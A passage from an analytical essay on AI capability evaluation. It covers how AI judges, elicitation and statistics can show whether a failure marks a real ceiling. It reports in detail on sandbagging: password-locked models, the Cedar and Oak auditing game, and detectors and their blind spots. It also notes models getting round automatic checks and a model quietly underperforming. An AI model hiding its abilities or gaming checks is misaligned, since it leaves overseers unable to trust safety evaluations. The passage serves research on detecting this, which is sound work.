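The correction may not carry over to other material, even on the same subject. *BenGER* (2026) tested AI judges on answers to German legal problems, using a statistic that must reach 0.5 before a judge can replace a human reviewer. Against one expert's marks, GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.60 on answers written by people and 0.00 on answers written by AI systems. There were too few reviewers for a firm conclusion, but a judge tested only on human work would have seemed ready to mark AI work. Zhang and Yang found a similar gap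 when a new version of Google's Gemma replaced the old one. The new judge was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on 48 proposals selected for testing, but by only 0.11 on a wider pool.

Beyond the hardest tasks with known answers, the evaluator has to assume that the judge's approval rates for right answers (t) and wrong answers (f) stay the same, or keep changing as they did before. Suppose a judge approves 95 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones on the known tasks. Suppose also that wrong answers are more convincing on harder tasks, and the judge approves 60 per cent of them. A system that is right half the time on the harder tasks would get 77.5 per cent approval. An estimate based on the old rates would put its success at 77 per cent, so the evaluator would not notice that the system had passed the limit of its competence.

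Measuring both rates at several levels of difficulty would at least show whether they were already changing as tasks got harder. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents a method for panels of weak overseers that does not assume new cases resemble old ones, but it requires someone to observe the outcome of each action afterwards.

### Judges that fail differently, and errors a person can confirm

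Using AI judges of different origins helps if they miss different things. When two judges disagree, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer, just as a system that contradicts itself must have made a mistake somewhere. Judges that agree may still both have made the same mistake.

An evaluator who relies on agreement between AI judges on harder tasks therefore assumes that the judges still make different errors on those tasks. The evaluator can check this only on tasks with known answers. Goel and colleagues give some reason to doubt it, since they found that even models from different developers made more similar mistakes as they became more accurate. Choosing judges that make different mistakes on tasks with known answers is safer than simply picking them from different developers.

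An evaluator can also ask the judge to show an error in a way that a person can check, such as by giving the line where a proof goes wrong or an input that makes a program fail. But the final score has to follow from the points checked. The new version of Mistral-Small gave specific reasons for its scores, and someone who checked only the reasons would have missed that nearly all the scores were the same.

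This approach assumes that mistakes on harder tasks still have short proofs and that the judge can find them. If a person confirms mistakes in 60 of 100 answers at some level of difficulty, the system was right at most 40 per cent of the time in that test, however unreliable the judge is. If the judge finds no mistakes, the person has nothing to confirm, and the judge's approval is only as reliable as the judge.

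## When a system fails, has its limit been found?

An evaluator who plants a flaw in a proof and asks a system to find it can tell when the answer is wrong. A wrong answer alone doesn't show that the system has reached the limit of its competence, because the error has at least five other possible causes.

| Other cause of the failure | How to tell it from a real ceiling | Does the evaluator need correct marks? |
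|---|---|---|
| The question is faulty or ambiguous | Repair it, or build one from a known answer, and test again | Yes, though a machine may supply them |
| Elicitation was too weak | Add tools, computing time or training and see whether the score rises | Yes |
| The system refused | Count refusals separately, then train the system to comply and test again | Only for the second test |
| A strong ability has an odd gap | Try similar tasks and harder ones | Yes |
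| The system was sandbagging | Train it on a few good answers, or compare its replies to one question asked in several ways | Only for the training |

An evaluator can infer that a failure marks the limit of a system's competence only by ruling out every other explanation, because no test detects that limit directly. The inference is therefore only as reliable as the weakest check used to rule those explanations out.

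### Faulty questions and hidden refusals

A question that strong systems fail as often as weak ones probably doesn't measure the intended ability. An evaluator with reliable scores can spot such a question without understanding it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted response curves to 5,067 questions from eight safety benchmarks, using up to 192 models. The steepness of the curves varied about tenfold within every benchmark. A nearly flat curve is a reason to inspect the question, but this check doesn't help with a question that every system fails.

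Refusals are usually easy to see, but not always. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at first worked below its full ability on requests related to building highly capable AI, without telling users. Anthropic has since changed this. An outsider who tested the model's skill at AI research before the change might have mistaken the effect of a safeguard for the limit of the model's ability.

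### How much help changes a score

The elicitation gap is the difference between how well a system does in a test and the best it could do with more help, and it can be very large. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which one model passed between 20 and 80 per cent of 89 command-line tasks, depending on its scaffolding. If the tasks were all equally hard, the logistic formula would put the model's ability 1.4 levels below their difficulty with the worst scaffolding and 1.4 levels above it with the best. The model's apparent ceiling would have moved by almost three levels without any change to the model itself.

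Smaller losses add up too. *Frontier Lag* calculates that if a test is weak in nine respects, and each weakness lowers the system's score by 10 per cent, only 39 per cent of the score is left. This assumes that the losses are independent, but one kind of help can partly make up for the lack of another. The audit also estimates from published comparisons that a system keeps 53 per cent of its score without good scaffolding and 69 per cent without tools. Those comparisons changed the model as well as the set-up, so the figures are only illustrations. Readers often can't tell how large the gap is in a given study. Of the articles on reasoning models that the audit read in full, only 21 per cent stated whether the model's reasoning was switched on.

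An evaluator can also give a model too much help. Riegler and colleagues built a very small language model into a system for finding security flaws, and the system found all nine flaws planted in a program. Without the hand-built components, the same model found none that made the program crash and named the right line of code for only two, so most of the system's ability had come from those components.

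In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) suggest that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself supply the ability. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. An evaluator worried about criminals using the model would still have to count what it can do with a dictionary, since criminals can give it one.

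### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that failure on an easy task does not prove that harder ones are out of reach, though evaluators often treat it as proof. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and point out that there are many kinds of goals and environments, with no natural way to combine them into one scale. Because AI systems differ from humans in structure and history, their abilities are likely to form a strange pattern compared with the familiar human one, with superhuman skill and surprising errors even within the same subject.

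Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image recognition. Researchers can make a program that usually recognises objects well mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Critics have concluded that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation of Ilyas and colleagues, who found in 2019 that the programs respond consistently to features that people cannot see. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that they lack intelligence.

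A single failure is much weaker evidence of low ability if even strong systems have blind spots. Suppose an evaluator is deciding whether a system has an ability of 2 or 8, and the system fails a question of difficulty 2. Under the logistic formula, a system with an ability of 2 fails such a question half the time, and one with an ability of 8 fails it about once in 400 attempts, so the failure favours the lower ability by about 200 to 1. Now suppose that blind spots make every system, however strong, fail one easy question in ten. The stronger system then fails about 10 per cent of the time and the weaker one 55 per cent, so the failure favours the lower ability by only about 5 to 1. Three unrelated failures would bring the odds back to about 150 to 1, but three failures caused by the same blind spot would be little stronger evidence than one.

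No single level of difficulty marks the limit of a system that can pass hard tasks but fail easier ones, like Burden's chess program that could beat a world champion but lose to an amateur. An evaluator who uses an easy test to screen for a dangerous ability, and stops when the system fails, may therefore miss that ability. Stopping there is safe only if the easy task is a necessary step in the dangerous one and the system has no way around it.

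Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't estimate how common these gaps are, and in some areas difficulty predicts success fairly well, as it did for Hernández-Orallo's number and word series. Their argument also applies to successes. For instance, a high IQ test score is weak evidence that an AI system has the other abilities that tend to go with such a score in people.

### Suspicious patterns in the marks

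A system that holds back on some questions may produce an odd pattern of passes and failures. For example, an examinee with an ability of 4 has about a 78 per cent chance of passing a question of difficulty 2 and failing one of difficulty 6. The chance of the reverse is only 1.4 per cent, although both results score one out of two. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable such a pattern is over a whole test.

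Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set their threshold so that it would flag one ordinary model in ten. At that threshold, the statistic caught at least 80 per cent of the runs in which a model underperformed on only some questions, but missed most of the runs in which it underperformed on all of them. A model that does worse on everything looks like a weaker model, and detecting the underperformance requires an earlier, trusted measurement of its ability. The questions were harmful requests, and in the altered runs the model was only more cautious than usual, so the experiment did not test whether the statistic can find hidden knowledge. The statistic would also flag an honest system with an unusual gap in its abilities.

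A score well below chance on a multiple-choice test can also be a sign that a system is hiding what it knows. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, and will get 15 or fewer only about once in a hundred tests. An examinee who gets only five right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) looked for such scores in small models instructed to underperform, and did not find them. One of them, a Llama model, instead chose option E 21 percentage points more often. An evaluator with a record of the model's usual spread of answers could notice that shift without an answer key. Larger models might avoid right answers more precisely, in which case checking for below-chance scores could work on them.

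*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) derives a statistical test from a system's scores over a series of evaluations. The test is a theoretical proposal, and *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes it as untested in practice.

### Bringing a suppressed ability back

An evaluator can try to remove sandbagging instead of looking for signs of it. Greenblatt and colleagues studied this with models that performed well only if the prompt contained a password. The researchers knew the password, so they could measure the hidden ability and see how much of it an evaluator without the password could recover.

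Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, a single demonstration usually did so. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the trained model outperformed it but did not regain its full ability, however many demonstrations were used. When researchers lacked good demonstrations but could recognise good answers, rewarding those answers also recovered most of the ability, provided the model was first trained on tolerable examples.

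These were small models from 2024. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) later also found that training on a few examples restores abilities hidden in this way. Neither result shows that training would work as well on a system that underperformed for reasons of its own.

A method by Tice and colleagues needs no demonstrations. It adds random noise to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Noise normally makes a model perform worse. But if the model is sandbagging, the noise may disrupt whatever holds its performance down before it does much damage to the ability itself, so the score can rise. The evaluator tries several amounts of noise and compares the best score with the original.

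### A contest between two teams

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators could detect sandbagging without knowing which models were doing it. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, performed below their ability unless a hidden condition was met. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were honest, though two had distracting habits such as switching languages or using double negatives. A blue team of similar size had to say which models were sandbagging, and on which of five benchmarks. It could compare the five models with a weak model it knew to be honest.

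In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of work and could not train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin for each model would do on average. It correctly flagged Oak, but it also flagged all three honest models and wrongly declared Cedar the only one fit for release. In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. It caught Cedar and correctly cleared Maple, but it wrongly cleared Oak, so it was right about two of the five.

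The methods differed greatly in how well they worked.

- Reading the answers failed against Cedar, whose mistakes looked just like a weaker model's. Mahran's argument that behaviour can't expose a perfect imitation suggests why more reading might not have helped.
- Prompting misled the team. It tried sixteen different instructions, including Bible verses, and some honest models improved more than Cedar did.
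- Probes, which are simple programs trained to detect deception in a model's internal activity, gave high readings for Cedar on many tests. But the double negatives also set them off, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.
- Training on one correct demonstration of a task worked best. It restored Cedar's full performance. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak's security tasks, where it would have raised the score by about 35 percentage points.
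- Training the models to stop refusing ended the refusals but restored none of the hidden performance.

After the contest, Taylor and colleagues also tried adding noise. On tasks where a model was sandbagging, its best score with noise was on average 1.09 times the original, compared with 1.04 times on tasks where it was performing normally. A model that starts at 50 per cent would therefore reach about 55 per cent if sandbagging and 52 if not. The results varied too much for a single one to be informative, and keeping the best of several noisy runs is likely to produce some improvement by luck alone. Models that had only been instructed to underperform roughly doubled their scores.

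The blue team had done better in an earlier trial with simpler models, catching one of two sandbagging models and accusing no honest ones. The contest had only ten models in all and one blue team, so it can't establish how often evaluators would succeed. The red team could also shape its models directly, which may have made them harder to detect than a model that has to reason its way to underperforming. But such a model might resist retraining, and Cedar and Oak did not.

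### Why the tests need honestly weak models

Studies that test sandbagging detectors need a control group of models that do badly because they lack the ability. Without one, a detector that called every poor performer dishonest would get a perfect score.

Yew shows what can go wrong. It was a copy of the weak model that the blue team already trusted, padded with layers that did nothing so that it looked larger. The team expected more of a larger model and found ordinary mistakes suspicious, such as repeating a command that had already failed. It put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95 per cent in both phases. (Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated such figures, because the rules required at least 90 per cent confidence to win.)

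Training on demonstrations also produced false alarms. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on hard science questions by 10 percentage points, and the blue team continued to suspect it. Nearly every model reached a perfect score at noughts and crosses after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could repeat the winning moves. Oak's score on security tasks rose 35 points, much more than the 13 points that the hidden condition restored. A score can rise because the system stopped hiding an ability, got the help it needed to use one, or learned a new one.

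A second kind of control compares honest and dishonest runs of the same model. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a detector that caught 89 per cent of sandbagging when the honest and dishonest answers came from different models. When both came from the same model, it caught 2 per cent, because it had learned to tell the models apart. Similarly, they found that AI monitors that read a model's answers and rate how suspicious they are tended to give wrong answers high ratings whether or not the model was honest.

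Even a good detector gives many false alarms if sandbagging is rare. Suppose one weak-looking model in a hundred is sandbagging, and a detector catches 80 per cent of the sandbagging models but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. Out of 10,000 weak-looking models, it will flag 80 that are sandbagging and 990 that are not, so only about one alarm in thirteen is correct.

Good controls are hard to find. Taylor and colleagues could not reliably verify that a model had really lost an ability, so they required each honest model to score within five points of the model it came from. Someone testing the world's most capable system on a task that only it can attempt has no such original model to compare it with.

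### When nobody can mark the answers

Most of these methods depend on someone knowing which answers are correct. Fine-tuning needs correct demonstrations, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, needs someone who can recognise them. Adding noise requires an evaluator who can see the score go up, and a person-fit statistic is calculated from answers already marked right or wrong.

An evaluator might train the system on tasks people can mark and hope the effect carries over to tasks they can't. Greenblatt and colleagues found that it often did, even between abilities hidden behind different passwords. Cedar was sandbagging on many tasks, and training it on one science question raised its score by 17 percentage points on the security tasks and by 41 at noughts and crosses. But Oak was sandbagging only on the security tasks, and training it on other subjects did not change its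 score on them. A system that hides one dangerous ability would resemble Oak. Even if the effect did carry over to a task nobody can mark, the evaluator would see that the answers had changed but not whether they had improved.

An evaluator who cannot check a system's answers can still compare them with one another. *Same Question, Different Lies* describes a method, C³, that asks the same question in several forms and measures how much the answers differ. The idea is that a real weakness causes similar errors each time, while a system that is pretending has to choose how to fail each time, and its choices don't match. Lin and colleagues report that a check of this kind caught 67 per cent of sandbagging while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of honest cases. *Playing Dumb* compares biosecurity questions phrased as a test with the same questions phrased casually. When models were told to underperform,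 their accuracy differed between the two versions by more than 50 percentage points. That comparison used known answers, but an evaluator without them could look for changes in a model's answers between the two versions.

The assumption that a system fails consistently when it lacks an ability is doubtful. GPT-4 often gave inconsistent forecasts when Fluri and colleagues reworded their questions, though nobody suspected it of hiding anything. A system that hid its ability by always failing in the same way would also pass as honest.

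Sandbagging is hard to measure when a model's true ability may be unknown, so *Propensities Please* (2026) tests whether the model is willing to sandbag instead. It gives the model ordinary data-analysis questions, which the evaluator can mark, and leads it to believe that a good score would count as evidence of a dangerous ability. If the model then does worse than usual, it is willing to sandbag. From this the evaluator learns something about whether to trust the model's failures on tasks that can't be marked. The result doesn't show what the model can do on those tasks, and a model might behave differently when more is at stake.

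### Looking inside the model

Interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, can sometimes reveal that a system is suppressing an ability. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, examined attention heads, components that pass information between parts of a text. They had four models answer the same 400 questions, once honestly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly, and recorded which heads tended to be active together. In the sandbagging runs, heads that normally worked as a group were less closely connected. This held for all four models and all four ways of dividing the heads into groups.

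The researchers then switched off the heads whose connections had weakened most. This restored more of the models' suppressed performance than switching off the same number of heads at random. Honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 percentage points, so the heads contributed little to the ability itself.

This method relies on an honest run of the same model. An evaluator who doesn't know how to make a system do its best can't be sure which run is honest, and one who does know has little need of the method. It might still help if the pattern learned on harmless tasks also appeared on dangerous ones, but results from lie detectors are discouraging. Anthropic researchers trained models to recognise their own lies. The resulting detectors rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random truth 95 per cent of the time for familiar kinds of lie and 70 to 75 per cent of the time for new kinds,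 where guessing would give 50 per cent.

A model's internal activity can also wrongly suggest that it is underperforming on purpose. Taylor and colleagues looked for interpretable features, patterns of activity that seem to stand for an idea, in the honest model from which Cedar and Oak were made. During the tests, the most active feature was labelled as an assistant explaining why it can't fulfil an unethical request, although the model hadn't refused anything.

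Failing to find an ability is much weaker evidence than finding one. If a probe detects the right answer inside a model that gives a wrong one, the model has probably not reached its limit. But if the probe finds nothing, the model may still represent the answer in a way the probe wasn't trained to detect. Training such a probe usually takes examples with known answers, which don't exist for a task that nobody can mark. Proving that an ability is missing would require ruling out every way the network might perform the task, including by combining skills it uses for other things, and none of these methods does this.

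### Arguing from inability

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. In the simplest kind, the developer argues that the system failed tests of a dangerous ability, therefore lacks it, and therefore can't do the harm in question. This requires several assumptions:

- The tests cover every practical route to the harm, including routes that people would not think of.
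- The marks are right.
- Users won't get more out of the system than the evaluators did, even with tools that appear after its release.
- The system was trying to do well.

Some of these assumptions have supporting evidence. For example, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported no overt signs of sandbagging in a set of recent test runs, but Cedar gave no overt signs either. The assumption about users is easier to defend if the system fails by a wide margin, because small improvements in elicitation would not change the result.

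In the system card for GPT-5.6, the report that accompanied its release, OpenAI argued that its models did not reach Critical, the highest cybersecurity risk level in its framework. The models could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits, but in tests they failed to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves. By September 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which it described as its first model to reach Critical. The two findings are compatible because they concern different models, but they show how quickly a conclusion about what AI systems can't do may go out of date.

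In its cards, Anthropic distinguishes two levels of biological and chemical risk. At CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. At CB-2, it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic reached the same conclusion for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and released the public version, Fable 5.1, with the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

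A developer that can't rule out an ability can also act as if the system had it. OpenAI did this with GPT-5 in 2025, applying the safeguards for High biological risk without "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In its safety case, the developer then has to show that the safeguards work, which evaluators can test more directly than the absence of an ability.

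A system with safeguards against misuse might still act covertly on its own. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that the model's "observed covert capabilities" did not reduce its confidence in its assessment, and rated the overall alignment risk as very low. The word "observed" matters because Anthropic could have written the same about a model that had hidden some of its abilities. The low rating therefore has to rest partly on evidence that the model is not inclined to deceive.

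## When can one conclude that there is no ceiling?

The claim that a system has no ceiling could cover only tasks like those in the test, every task up to some stated difficulty, or every task of the same kind, however hard. If the system passes every test, its perfect score supports the first version of the claim, within limits that a short calculation makes exact, but no score can support the third.

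### What a perfect score allows

Suppose a system fails a share p of a large collection of tasks, and an evaluator picks n of them at random. The system passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. If a value of p makes this probability smaller than 5 per cent, the evaluator can rule it out with the usual 95 per cent confidence. The largest value left is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n unless n is small. After a perfect score on 60 tasks, the failure rate could still be as high as 4.9 per cent. After 300 tasks it could be 1 per cent.

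The same formula gives the number of tasks a system must pass, without a single failure, to establish a given success rate.

| Success rate to establish | Tasks to pass without a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

If the ceiling is the difficulty at which a system succeeds half the time, success on five random tasks of a given difficulty is enough to show that the ceiling is higher. Testing for high reliability takes far more tasks. In January 2026 METR estimated that measuring where models stop being 99 per cent reliable would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of difficulty.

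A test of that size has to be almost free of mistakes. If one task in a hundred is faulty, a random set of 300 has only a 5 per cent chance of containing no faulty tasks, so even a flawless system would probably miss a perfect score. Lenient marking, by contrast, can hide a system's failures. If the marker notices only 40 per cent of wrong answers, 60 approvals in a row are consistent with a failure rate as high as 12 per cent. If it notices none, they are consistent with any failure rate.

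The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. Sixty questions built from six templates, with only the numbers changed, may provide little more evidence than six questions, and six passes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 39 per cent.

The bound covers only the collection from which the evaluator picked. Random choice gives every task in that collection the same chance of being tested, so the tested tasks can represent the rest of the collection but not tasks outside it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that real-world tasks do not come from a standardised test set, so using a score to predict performance on them assumes that the test resembles them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the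 two that lead its capabilities index.

### One test for many settings

A system may have to work in many settings, such as twenty hospitals with different patients. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) calculates how many test cases an evaluator needs to estimate the failure rate in all of them.

For one hospital, about 385 random cases are enough for an estimate within 5 percentage points. Halving that error takes four times as many. If the hospitals have nothing in common, results from one can't be used to estimate the others, so twenty hospitals need about 7,700 cases for the same 5-point margin, or somewhat more if all twenty estimates have to be right together. Wu and colleagues prove that unless the settings are related in some way, choosing cases more cleverly can't prevent the number needed from growing like this.

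Hospitals that overlap can share a sample. Suppose they all treat the same kinds of children and adults, but the share of children varies from 20 to 80 per cent. The evaluator can test the system on equal numbers of both and then adjust the weights. For a hospital where 80 per cent of patients are children, each child counts 1.6 times and each adult 0.4 times. Uneven weights make the estimate less precise, and the average squared weight measures the loss:

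0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 1.36

The shared sample therefore has to be about 36 per cent larger than it would be with equal weights. If twenty hospitals have nothing in common, each case counts twenty times for its own hospital and not at all for the others. The average squared weight is then 20, so sharing a sample does not reduce the total number of cases needed.

In the general formula of Wu and colleagues, the number of cases grows in proportion to

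(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

Here m is the number of settings, ε is the error the evaluator will accept, and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it in any setting. 1 + V is the average squared weight in the worst setting, given the best possible shared sample. Because m appears in the formula only inside a logarithm, going from 20 hospitals to 10,000 would only about double the sample, with a δ of 5 per cent and the same range of patients.

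Wu and colleagues assume that the evaluator knows what each setting contains. An evaluator who cannot perceive the difference that matters cannot choose the right weights. For example, patients at two hospitals may be the same ages but differ in a tissue feature that no doctor has noticed. A sample balanced by age would then give a false sense of coverage.

### What a claim up to a stated difficulty needs

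To claim that a system has no ceiling below difficulty 10, an evaluator must show that the test included tasks of difficulty 10 and that the system's passes on them were genuine.

The marks must not depend on whether the evaluator can follow the answers, or a system could pass by being convincing. Automatic marking helps but sometimes still relies on people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models sometimes get round an automatic check without doing the task, so software and staff flag suspicious runs and several people review them. If none of them recognises the trick, the run counts as a pass.

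The difficulty scale should extend beyond the level in the claim, and preferably beyond what the system can do. If the system passes every task, the evaluator cannot tell whether the highest labels still track difficulty. Success at a claimed level of 10 means more if the system starts to fail at 13, because the scale then evidently measures something that is hard for this system. The best evidence that there is no ceiling up to a given level is therefore that the system reaches one at a higher level. Scales built from hidden rules have an advantage here because they can include tasks that no present system solves.

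The evaluator also needs proof, such as a planted answer, that the hardest tasks have solutions, since failures on a few impossible ones would look like the start of a ceiling. Some deliberately impossible tasks are still useful, because a pass on one shows that the marker is faulty. Weaker systems should fail the hardest tasks. Under the logistic formula, an examinee with an ability of 4 passes tasks of difficulty 8 only 2 per cent of the time. If it passes half of them, their real difficulty is nearer 4, perhaps because they have a shortcut.

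The tasks must be new to the system. A system that has memorised 90 per cent of a test and can do half of the rest will score 95 per cent. New tasks of a familiar type can still overstate its competence, because developers can train models on anything that a machine can mark. METR's January article points out that, to avoid overestimating real-world performance, a test's designers would have to make more realistic tasks than the developers do.

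Finally, the response curve should stay flat as difficulty rises. Suppose a system succeeds 98 per cent of the time at difficulty 4, 95 per cent at 5 and 88 per cent at 6. The logistic formula predicts these same high scores for a system with a ceiling at 8. If the system instead scored 98 per cent at every level, its few failures would probably have some cause other than difficulty, such as careless reading. However, reliably telling 98 per cent from 95 takes nearly 600 tasks at each level.

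### How METR ran out of hard tasks

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. It has models attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a logistic curve to each model's results. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which its fitted success rate is 50 per cent. The horizon is therefore a capability ceiling measured in human working time. It is not how long the model can work, since models usually finish much faster than people.

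How long a task takes a human captures only part of what makes it hard for a model. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

At the end of 2025, METR's task set began to run short of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In January 2026 METR expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In its progress report for February, METR already described the larger set as "nearly saturated".

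METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, though others put the upper end at 60. Estimating a horizon requires plenty of tasks on both sides of it, and METR had few that were long enough for the model to fail. If a system passes three of five equally hard tasks, its true success rate could be anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent. The newsletter Understanding AI observed that nobody could therefore tell whether the recent acceleration in time horizons was real or a statistical artefact.

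The interval still allows METR to say with some confidence that the model had no ceiling below a difficulty of 5.3 hours, the interval's lower end. This claim is limited to a success rate of one half and to tasks like those in the set.

The labels on the long tasks were also weak, since only 5 of the 31 longest had measured human times and the rest had estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, notes that for some tasks no human attempt had succeeded. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changes by less than 10 per cent in every version of this analysis, so the trend is much better established than any one model's ceiling.

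Equal steps in human time are not equal steps in difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-examined the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the systems, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten.

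As the estimate came to depend more on the longest tasks, it also came to depend more on how those tasks were analysed. In March METR reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, with less effect on older ones. In May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In June METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper bound quickly, but could not establish one. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model had misread some subtle instructions and had chosen poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. For Mythos 5.1, in September, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a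 few tests of its own. In November METR called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on tasks with checkable results. It was "uncertain", but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

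Models did poorly on the open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Adding tasks that today's models fail improves the scale, but METR had to rely on people's opinions to mark the evaluation designs, which makes the marking less reliable. This problem will get worse if models come to design evaluations whose value the staff cannot see.

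A time horizon also applies to only one kind of work. METR's January article reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks with figures from real work inside two AI companies. Naam estimates that the projections for an 80 per cent success rate are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

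Some people argue that an AI system as general as a person would have an infinite time horizon, and therefore no ceiling on this scale. METR's January article describes this as a good argument but explains why the scale may stop being meaningful first. Most human projects that last months or years involve other people, but METR's tasks at the time involved no interaction with anyone. It is unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean a system could do a three-year project alone, or only with the guidance a manager normally gives.

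### Why more testing cannot settle the widest claim

Many computer programs store a whole number in 64 binary digits, so the largest number they can hold is 18,446,744,073,709,551,615. Such a program can add any two eighteen-digit numbers correctly but gets every sum of two twenty-digit numbers wrong. Its response curve is flat up to the limit and then drops to zero, so an evaluator who stopped at eighteen digits would have seen no sign of the drop.

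Testing can also miss failures inside the range it covers. Suppose a neural network adds hundred-digit numbers correctly, except that it loses any carry that travels through twenty columns. A carry travels through a column only if the column's two digits add up to 9, which happens in one random column in ten. Fewer than one random sum in 10^18 would expose the fault, so the network would almost certainly pass a million random tests. Someone who understands addition would try 999…9 + 1 and find the fault at once. An evaluator who does not understand a task has no way of knowing which questions would expose a fault like this.

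Wu and colleagues prove a general version for logic circuits. Suppose a task has 2^40 possible inputs, about 1.1 trillion, and a system fails only on one unbroken block of 275,000 of them. A million tests have about a one-in-four chance at best of hitting the block. If they miss it, the system's record is identical to that of a system that never fails. Even a small system can fail this way, because it only has to compare each input with two fixed numbers.

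This result is consistent with the 3/n rule. The block contains only one input in four million, so an evaluator can rightly conclude from the tests that failures are rare, but not that there are none. Rare failures matter if somebody is searching for them, or if they all lie among the hardest tasks. But the theorem describes a worst case, and real systems may not fail in hidden blocks. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but have not proved them.

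They also give an example in which a few tests are enough. A parity function reports whether a chosen set of an input's bits contains an odd number of ones. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If an evaluator knows that a system computes some parity function, the chance that a wrong one passes 20 random tests is less than one in a million. So few tests are enough only because the evaluator already knows the form of the mechanism.

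### Proofs about the mechanism

Knowing the whole mechanism can make testing unnecessary. Schoolbook addition works from right to left. In each column it adds the two digits and the carry, writes down the last digit of the result, and carries the rest. Each digit has ten possible values and the carry has two, so there are 200 cases, and a person can check that a program handles every one correctly.

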